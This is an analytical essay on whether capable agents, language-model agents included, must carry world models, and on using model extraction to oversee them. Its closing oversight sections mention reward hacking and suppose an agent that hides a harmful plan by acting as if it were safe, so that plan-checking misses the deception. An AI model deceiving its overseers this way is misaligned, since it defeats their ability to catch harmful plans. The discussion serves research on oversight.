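Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, describes language models' failures to reason as "only part of a much deeper problem". His opening example is an AI-generated video of a chess game in which one player reaches across the board and slides the opponent's pawn sideways. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) grants that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can represent game states and geographical coordinates, but calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

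The theorem implies a world model only for agents that succeed, so failures like the illegal pawn move do not refute it. It refutes Marcus only if language models meet its conditions.

### A model that only predicts text

Checking the conditions requires defining the environment. *From Tokens to States* (2026) fits any text predictor into the formalism by treating the text so far as the state and a token as an action, with a transition function that always appends the chosen token. Every transition probability is then 0 or 1, and a perfect extraction would recover only the rule that each action appends its token to the text. This environment also breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because text only grows and earlier states can't be revisited. The paper acknowledges that the transitions are trivial and that all the content is in the policy.

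The world that the text describes is a more interesting environment, but a text predictor has no goals and takes no actions in it. If its training texts include many stories about repairers facing a dead machine, and 70% of the repairers try the fuse, the predictor will continue such a story with the fuse about 70% of the time, whether or not the fuse is the better choice. It succeeds by matching the texts, so the failure rate δ, which compares an agent with the best way of achieving a goal, is undefined.

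A predictor may still learn a good deal about the world its text describes. Zhu points out that next-token prediction is not designed to teach dynamics but can do so, depending on the preceding text. After "he replaced the fuse and the machine...", the next word describes the effect of an action. After "the machine was dead, so he...", it describes a choice of action, as a policy's output would. After "the machine started again because he had...", it describes an action inferred from its result. Next-token training therefore gives practice at all three kinds of prediction.

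The predictor learns from this how often writers report each outcome. Suppose that replacing a fuse works 80% of the time, but repairers are twice as likely to write up a failure as a success. Successes then make up only two thirds of the written cases, so a predictor that is perfect by the standard of its training would put the transition probability at about 67% instead of 80%.

### Why predicting the next word is not a myopic goal

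The theorem about myopic agents does not show that language models can do without a world model, even though a next-word predictor also looks only one step ahead. An agent that pursues only next-step goals needs no world model because it only has to pick the best action, and a ranking of actions is enough for that, whereas a next-word predictor has to assign a probability to each possible word.

A predictor has to assign a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that stories about calls to the engineer's office end with an answer 30% of the time. A predictor that assigns 0.3 to an answer has the lowest possible average penalty, 0.611, while one that assigns 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.693. A myopic robot loses nothing if its probabilities are wrong but in the right order,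 whereas any error raises a predictor's average penalty. Like the urn with known odds, the penalty therefore favours exact probabilities.

One step in a text can also cover many steps in the world. After "he replaced the fuse, shut the panel and went home, and in the morning the machine was", the next word depends on what happened overnight. The theorem about myopic agents therefore gives no reason to think that text predictors can do without knowledge of dynamics. Because text predictors are not pursuing goals, the main theorem also gives no reason to think that they have that knowledge.

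### An agent with tools

A language model that acts through tools is much closer to the theorem's idea of an agent. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives an observation and a limited number of earlier turns, writes some reasoning, and samples an action. The environment returns the next observation. The table compares this set-up with the original proof's assumptions.

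| What the proof assumes | What a language-model agent with tools faces |
|---|---|
| One environment with fixed probabilities | A different codebase, website or customer in each task, which other people may change meanwhile |
| A finite number of states | A finite but unmanageable number, since a note of 100 keyboard characters has more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible contents |
| The agent sees the full state | Tool outputs and a limited stretch of history |
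| Every state is reachable from every other | Sent emails and payments that the agent cannot take back |
| The same goal and history always lead to the same action | Sampled actions |
| Goals with exact conditions for success | Requests in ordinary language, sometimes with automatic tests |
| Nearly the best achievable success on every goal up to depth n | Average scores on a chosen set of tasks |

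Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. Cifuentes allows sampled actions and hidden states, but only if the agent has unlimited time and achieves more than half of the best possible success. Nayebi's results, which use bets on future readings, do not require the agent to be able to return to earlier states. Language-model agents usually face hidden states. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the true state of a realistic environment may be too large to write into a prompt, so a summary can omit facts that determine what happens next.

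The assumption of a single environment is harder to relax. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the theorem covers one fixed environment, and that an agent which moves between environments without being told which one it is in must carry the relevant information in memory. Suppose the maintenance robot works in many buildings. The office answers 30% of calls in half of them and 70% in the other half. When the robot is offered the wager on ten radio calls in a new building, it cannot tell which kind of building it is in. For the robot, the chance of at most 4 answers is therefore the average of 0.850 and 0.047, or 0.449. The chance of at most 5 is 0.551, so the robot switches its bet at 5, and the outsider concludes that the office answers half its calls, which is wrong in every building.

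This robot's judgement is faultless, but it is not competent by the theorem's standard, which compares it with a policy suited to the particular building. In a building with a 30% rate, it makes the same losing bet at r = 4 as the robot that wrongly believed the rate was one half. If this robot first makes thirty practice calls, it can usually meet the standard, and an outsider can recover the rate from its choices, but its memory of those calls then contains the rate.

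Language models are in a similar position. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may encode what holds across environments, such as the effect of a standard command, but they cannot encode how a private database responds if the model never encountered it in training. Extracting a world model after the agent had explored the database would recover one stored in the record of the session, not one learned in training.

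The other obstacle is that language models often fail at long tasks. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* cites results from TRIP-Bench, whose tasks involve up to fifteen user turns and more than 150 tool calls. Success was at most 50% on the easy tasks and below 10% on the hard ones. If the best possible agent could complete nearly all of them, these figures correspond to average failure rates of at least 0.5 and 0.9, which are too high for Cifuentes's guarantee to apply. If an operator makes the language model always pick its most probable token, the original bound is still informative at a failure rate of 0.9, but only if the agent stays within that rate on every goal that is hundreds of sub-goals deep. Newer models may do better on TRIP-Bench, but the result would still be an average over chosen tasks, and the best achievable success rate on most such tasks is unknown.

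### Why long software tasks do not supply the missing evidence

The most widely cited evidence that language-model agents can handle long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure has risen steeply, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

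Even an exact time horizon would not measure goal depth. A typical programming task requires a program that passes certain tests. In the theorem's notation, this is the single sub-goal "eventually, be in a state where every test passes", which has depth 1 whether the work takes ten minutes or a month. An agent that can undo its mistakes can meet such a goal by trying repeatedly, so its success reveals almost nothing about what it knows of the probabilities of different outcomes. The goals in the proof allow only one attempt at each trial, whereas a human or AI programmer can run the tests, read the error message and try again.

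A success rate of one half could also mean that a model at its time horizon completes half the tasks every time and never completes the other half. Its failure rate on that second half is 1, so the original theorem guarantees nothing. Nayebi's result allows complete failures if the average failure rate is low, but its error bound includes about 1.33 times that average. At an average of 0.5, that term alone is 0.67, which is too large to be useful for a probability. The result concerns bets, not programming. The theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* also uses averages and relies on the same kind of bet.

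Long software tasks require an agent to anticipate, at least roughly, what its edits and commands will do, because an agent that was always wrong about this would waste most of its attempts. That inference is reasonable, but the time horizon can't be used to turn it into an error bound on any transition.

### Othello boards and legal moves

Other evidence comes from experiments that do not use the theorems. The best-known began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of the squares on which players had placed discs, and learned to predict legal next moves. Probes could still recover the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when the researchers altered that activity, the predicted moves changed as if the board had changed.

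The finding concerns the current state, but it is also indirect evidence about dynamics. In Othello, each new disc can flip several of the opponent's, and the network's input doesn't include the resulting board. To keep track of the board, the network has to apply some version of the flipping rule at every move. The experiment does not show whether it uses the true rule or a collection of shortcuts that usually give the same board. Later researchers who examined an Othello network's computations described them as a "bag of heuristics".

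In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games, then repeatedly assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1. Each time, they trained the network briefly on a small sample of labelled games and had it label other games. A network that relies on the board should always give the same label to games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards. The researchers ran the same test on networks that had learned to track a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

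| Task and network | Same state, same label: untrained | Same state, same label: trained | Different states told apart: untrained | Different states told apart: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Othello, Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Five positions, transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Five positions, LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |

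Mamba and LSTM are alternatives to the transformer.

After training on millions of Othello games, the transformer was no more consistent in how it treated identical boards, and all five types of network were worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues attributed this to the networks' tendency to treat different boards alike when the boards allow the same legal next moves. A network trained to draw the board often drew a wrong one that still had the right legal moves.

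This test also examines only the current state, not the rule for updating it. It shows which distinctions a network readily uses for a new task, not everything the network encodes, so it does not contradict the earlier probes. A network could encode the whole board in a form that brief training does not exploit. The result does fit the view that training forces a network to encode only the distinctions that training tests. The networks were also small and trained on only one game, so the result may not carry over to a language model with far more varied training.

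### Planets and forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor, even though it had been given 1% of the true values.

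On a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

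The force test concerns dynamics, because forces determine how a planet's motion changes. The network's original task, predicting what happens next, also concerns dynamics, and the network did it very well. So if a world model is an approximate transition function, the network had a good one for undisturbed orbits. But it lacked a single underlying law that it could apply to a new question. The experiment included no disturbances to the planets' motion, so it doesn't show what the network would predict if something disturbed them.

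Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing. They also used a simpler dataset, with one planet on an ideal ellipse around a fixed sun.

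Better prediction did not produce Newton's law by itself. The result depended on how many past positions the network could see.

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to past positions and extend the curve when it is given a long history, but it has to infer how the motion is changing when it is given only two positions. Forecasts were more accurate with the long history, so training for accuracy alone favours fitting an ellipse.

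The force result is less striking than it looks, because a network that accurately predicts a planet's next position from its last two has nearly computed the force already. Over a short time step, the force is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the present position plus the previous one. The experimenters also limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. They showed that a transformer can learn a local rule when its design leaves little alternative, but not that ordinary training leads it to learn one.

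If a collision knocked the planet off course halfway through the record, a network that used only the last two positions could still predict correctly, while one that fitted an ellipse to the whole record would mix two orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the local rule would work better in unfamiliar cases.

### Language models in mazes and games

Tests of full-scale language models give less clear results. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) assumes that a model with a real map of a maze should solve it equally well in any input format, but performance depended heavily on the format. This is evidence about how the models represent the maze and plan through it, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the effect of a move.

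*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) comes closer to dynamics. A language model read a written description of a game once and turned it into an explicit set of states and transitions. A Q-learning agent then practised in that environment, and the researchers compared its play with that of language models playing turn by turn from written descriptions. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of explicit transitions from the benefit of practice, since only the Q-learning agent trained on the game. The paper warns against reading the result as proof that language models have an inherent limitation. It attributes their weakness to trouble keeping the state updated over a long game, not to trouble working out the rules, which a language model had written down.

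### Training a language model to predict its environment

Developers can also train models directly for prediction. The Qwen team argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on the policy and neglected predicting what actions lead to. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two models that the team trained to make these predictions, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, software engineering, command lines, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Given the history and the agent's latest action, the model predicts the next observation. In one example, an agent runs a script, and the model has to predict the error message that appears when the computer runs out of memory.

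This is a world model of dynamics that predicts what the agent will observe. The team tested it on real interactions by five leading models, with judges scoring each predicted output against the real one, and reports that it outperformed existing leading models. Comparing a prediction with one real output does not show whether the predicted probabilities are right. If a command fails one time in ten, a simulator that always predicts success will match the real outcome nine times in ten.

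The team also used this training as a preparatory stage for agents and reports better results on seven benchmarks. If ordinary agents already predicted their environments well and made full use of those predictions, the extra training should have added little, so the gains suggest that they fell short in at least one of these respects. But the team notes that predicting observations also exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts, so the improvement may not come from a better model of the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on an environment's dynamics could track its state over long interactions, but that their reliability depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training covered and on the environment's complexity.

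The Qwen team also cites the theorem for the claim that an agent able to predict feedback can in principle do at least as well as one that cannot. This is true if the agent can ignore its predictions, but an agent that trusts bad predictions can easily do worse than one that makes none. The theorem does not support the claim, because it only shows that competent agents have a model.

### What can be claimed

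The missing measurement is feasible, at least for single transitions. Some software tests pass on some runs and fail on others for no visible reason. An experimenter could run such a test thousands of times from the same saved computer state to measure its pass rate, then offer a language-model agent the bets in plain words, such as a choice between at most 30 passes in 49 runs and more than 30. Because the agent samples its answers, the experimenter would have to repeat each question. The pass rate determines the best achievable chance of winning each bet, so the experimenter could calculate a failure rate for the agent's opening choices. The agent could get the pass rate from its record of the session if it had already run the test, and otherwise would have to rely on its training or on reading the code.

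Neither Suwandi nor the Qwen team bases its use of the theorem on a measurement of this kind. They can claim only that if a language-model agent does nearly as well as possible on a suitable range of bets about an environment whose probabilities stay fixed, then its choices determine an approximate model of that environment. No one has measured how close any language model comes to the best possible performance on such bets, in which environments, or to what depth.

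## Consequences claimed for building and overseeing agents

Richens and colleagues use their theorem to draw practical conclusions about how to train general agents, why a few tasks might produce broad abilities, where agents cannot be general, and how people could supervise agents that know more than they do. All four go beyond what the theorem proves, some further than others.

### Whether there is a model-free path

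Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods and is a reason to build agents around explicit models.

One motivation for model-free agents, which the paper traces to Brooks, is the hope of avoiding the hard work of modelling. The theorem counts against that hope. If the maintenance robot is to win every bet about radio calls, its choices must depend on how often the office answers, and it has to get that information from somewhere. Estimating a rate of 0.3 to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 calls, whether the robot stores the result as a probability or as a habit.

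The recommendation about training doesn't follow. The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture and training, so it gives no reason to prefer one training method over another. An agent can even acquire a model without predicting anything. Suppose a robot learns to copy an expert's first move on every bet. It has never made a prediction, and its training rewards only agreement with the expert, but its choices determine the answering rate as precisely as the expert's do. Zhu treats learning a policy from demonstrations and learning a world model as separate routes to generalist agents, alongside methods that learn both together, and the theorem is compatible with all of them.

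The case for training on a model has to rest on efficiency and convenience. One record of 84 calls serves every goal that involves the office, whereas a robot that adjusts its policy one goal at a time may have to learn the same fact repeatedly. Engineers can also inspect an explicit model. However, Richens and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn and that a model-based agent is only as good as its model. The theorem doesn't measure these advantages or drawbacks, but experiments can settle which matter more for a given task.

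### Wide abilities from a few simple tasks

Because competence on a small set of bets determines the whole transition function, Richens and colleagues suggest that a few simple tasks could give an agent knowledge that would, in principle, serve any well-defined goal.

Even with a perfect world model, choosing good actions can be hard in practice. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and specify exactly what every move does, but nobody knows the best move in most positions, and a beginner who has memorised the rules still plays badly.

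An agent may also hold its knowledge in a form it can't use for other tasks. A robot that stores one switching point per transition wins all the bets but has no routine for combining those numbers into a plan to mend a machine, though an engineer could extract the model and run a planner on it. Cifuentes showed that a robot can win the bets while moving at random, so it could place every bet perfectly and still take a very long time to reach the radio.

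Researchers could test the suggestion by training an agent only on the bets and then giving it ordinary goals without further practice. Richens and colleagues propose looking for sets of simple "universal" tasks that would be useful for training, but they do not report such an experiment.

Richens and colleagues also apply the idea to the evolution of human-level cognition, which some theories attribute to uncertain food supplies or complex social lives. They reply that simple either-or navigation tasks might have been enough if animals had to solve them at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death. This is doubtful because an animal choosing between two river crossings needs to know only which is safer, not the odds of surviving each. The odds would matter only if it faced a graded series of such choices. Death also violates the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached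 from every other.

### Environments that an agent cannot learn

The theorem also works in reverse: an agent that cannot learn how its world behaves cannot be competent on every goal. Rearranging the error bound gives

1 − δ ≤ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)ε²),

where ε is the error in the probability that the agent's choices imply. If the true probability is 0.5 and the choices imply 0.6, then at depth 501 the agent gets at most a tenth of the best achievable chance on some goal. The real figure is far worse, because it would place one of its bets on a side that wins about once in a thousand times.

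Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can provide such a model in advance, the agent has to learn as it goes, and it can learn only as fast as it can observe the relevant events. If a robot can make only one call a day, and one call in a thousand reaches the fire station, it needs about 27 years to see that happen ten times.

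This limit is narrower than it sounds. Randomness alone is not an obstacle. Nobody can predict whether the office will answer the next call, but its answering rate is easy to learn, and the robot's failure rate is measured against the best possible agent facing the same randomness. The limit also concerns only a guarantee over all goals up to some depth. A farmer who can't forecast the weather still brings in most harvests by watching the sky and changing plans. Finally, the limit depends on what the agent can learn, which may be more than people can. Richens and colleagues point to AI systems that already make good predictions in domains people cannot yet model.

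### Checking plans against the agent's own model

Such systems are hard to supervise, and several safety proposals depend on a predictive model that people can use to check an agent's plans before it acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches one version in code. The agent proposes an action, a world model simulates the next ten steps, and a verifier estimates the risk. If the simulated steps break a hard rule, the system substitutes a safe action. If the verifier is uncertain, a person decides. Otherwise the agent goes ahead, and the system logs both the proposed action and the one it carried out.

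This loop needs a good world model, and people may be unable to build one in the areas where the agent's knowledge most exceeds theirs. Richens and colleagues propose extracting the model from the agent. They note that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. They expect problems such as reward hacking, where an agent scores well in ways its designers did not intend, to arise at the same stage. They leave scalable extraction methods to future work.

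The most obvious difficulty is the number of questions. The table assumes five actions, 49 trials per bet and an arbitrary speed of a thousand questions a second.

| | 20 states | 1 million states |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions to measure | 2,000 | 5 trillion |
| Questions, trying every value of r | 98,000 | 245 trillion |
| Questions, with binary search | 12,000 | 30 trillion |
| Time with binary search | 12 seconds | About 950 years |

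A million states is still a small world, since twenty on/off sensors have about that many combinations of readings.

An outsider can ask fewer questions by using goals that name sets of states. They can ask whether an action ever leads to any of half a million states, then split that set and repeat. If each action has at most five possible results, finding and measuring them takes about 230 questions for each state and action. The total is then about 1.2 billion questions, which would take two weeks. Checking a single plan with a hundred simulated runs of ten steps involves at most 1,000 combinations of state and action, and therefore about 230,000 questions.

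These savings make rare events easier to miss. With 49 trials, an optimal agent acts as if any outcome less likely than about 1.4% never happens, and a hundred simulated runs will often miss an outcome that is almost as rare. Safety checks are largely meant to catch rare and irreversible accidents, and the original theorem excludes irreversible ones.

The count would be higher for an agent whose answers vary. Levine lists a related open problem for the causal theorem of Richens and Everitt, which is to determine how many sampled answers an outsider needs to recover the agent's model to a given accuracy.

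### Whose variables the model uses

Each question used to extract an agent's world model names a state, an action and a next state, so someone must first list the states. Suppose an overseer's list includes "machine running" but omits gas leaks, and the robot knows that a certain repair leaves the machine running but leaking one time in five. Extraction correctly reports how often the machine runs after the repair, and the verifier approves the repair without learning of the leak, because no question mentioned leaks. The overseer learns only what the robot knows about the things they thought to ask, even though the reason for extracting a model was that the robot knows more than they do.

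A longer list would not solve the deeper problem behind Levine's question about whose variables a recovered model uses. Models explain observations with latent (unobserved) variables, and two models can make identical predictions even if their latent variables don't match.

For example, suppose two lamps each show red or green equally often and agree 80% of the time. In one model, a hidden fault affects both lamps, and each lamp reflects it correctly 88.7% of the time. In another, the first lamp always shows the hidden state correctly and the second shows it correctly 80% of the time. Both models predict the lamps equally well, but their hidden variables match only about 89% of the time.

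According to Levine, Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translation, called "natural latents", still work when they hold only approximately. Eisenstat's "condensation" is another line of work, about how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions. An overseer would need a result of this kind to be confident that an agent's concept of "safe" corresponds to anything in the overseer's vocabulary.

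### Why behaviour does not reveal both goals and beliefs

Extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour also assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given, because a hidden preference, such as one for left turns, can look like a belief about the office. Levine, citing a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, writes that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour without further assumptions.

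Arithmetic shows why. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the probability of each possible course of events by its value, and its choices depend only on the products. Consider two robots at a radio where the office answers 30% of calls:

- One believes that the office answers half its calls, and cares only about meeting its goal.
- The other knows that the rate is 0.3, but for each answered call along the way it values success 5/3 times as much, and for each unanswered call 5/7 times as much.

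For the second robot, an answered call contributes 0.3 × 5/3 = 0.5 to the product and an unanswered call contributes 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The first robot's numbers are the same, so the robots make identical choices in every bet about calls, however long. Even the urn with known odds doesn't distinguish them, and extraction returns 0.5 for both. They need different corrections, though, because one has a false belief and the other has an odd preference.

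Researchers get round this by assuming part of the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes a model of the environment. Even then, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions typically fit the same policy, and that a wrong assumption about how goals lead to behaviour can make the inference unsound. Observing the agent in several chosen environments removes only part of the ambiguity, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

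In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead attributed people's mistakes to false beliefs about how their actions work. They found, in simulation and with 12 participants, that this inferred people's intentions more accurately. (Sergey Levine is not the Levine who wrote about joint recovery.)

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) infers goals and beliefs together by listing the possible goals, initial states and beliefs in advance and weighing every combination by Bayes's rule. The inferred beliefs concern the state of the world, such as which box holds a key, and not its dynamics. Each possible belief divides a fixed number of units of confidence among the possible states. With five units, there are 2,002 possible beliefs about 10 states and about 92 million about 100. If the list omits robots that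 enjoy answered calls, the method will have to explain such a robot's behaviour in some other way.

For oversight, the assumption about goals is the hardest to accept, because people most want to check an agent's plans when they aren't sure that it shares their aims. An agent that wanted approval for a harmful plan could choose its moves as if the plan were safe. Extraction uses only the agent's first moves, so the procedure would not reveal the deception. Overseers could compare some of the extracted probabilities with real trials, but if one of 2,000 entries is false, a check of 200 random entries will miss it nine times in ten.

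### When conditions change

An agent's behaviour under familiar conditions may not reveal what it will do under new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that acts optimally according to its own model and knows exactly what its decisions lead to in its training environment. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their results.

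In their medical example, the agent chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply opposite choices:

| Chance of success after the change | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent has the first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
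| If the agent has the second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The observer can work out only that B's advantage, in the agent's view, is between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Broadly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in training.

They also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an agent believes its decisions to be. Judgements of harm often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which transition probabilities generally don't determine. An overseer who can question the agent can learn more than one who can only watch it, but a transition function extracted under the old conditions would generally still not show what would have happened otherwise.

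### Attempts so far

Lu and colleagues come close to using extraction for oversight. They intend their certification to show operators where they can rely on an agent's long-term planning, but it works only when the overseers already know the true probabilities. Letcher and colleagues used the models they recovered to plan for new goals, not to check what the agents were about to do.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for building the model in from the start. Its proposed agents would refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic summary of it that verification software can analyse. The paper is a research proposal, though it cites methods that learn models with measurable errors and use them to improve policies with safety guarantees. With this approach, the overseer would not have to question the agent trillions of times,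 and the choice of variables would be part of the design. The overseer would still need evidence that the agent acts on the model that the software checks.
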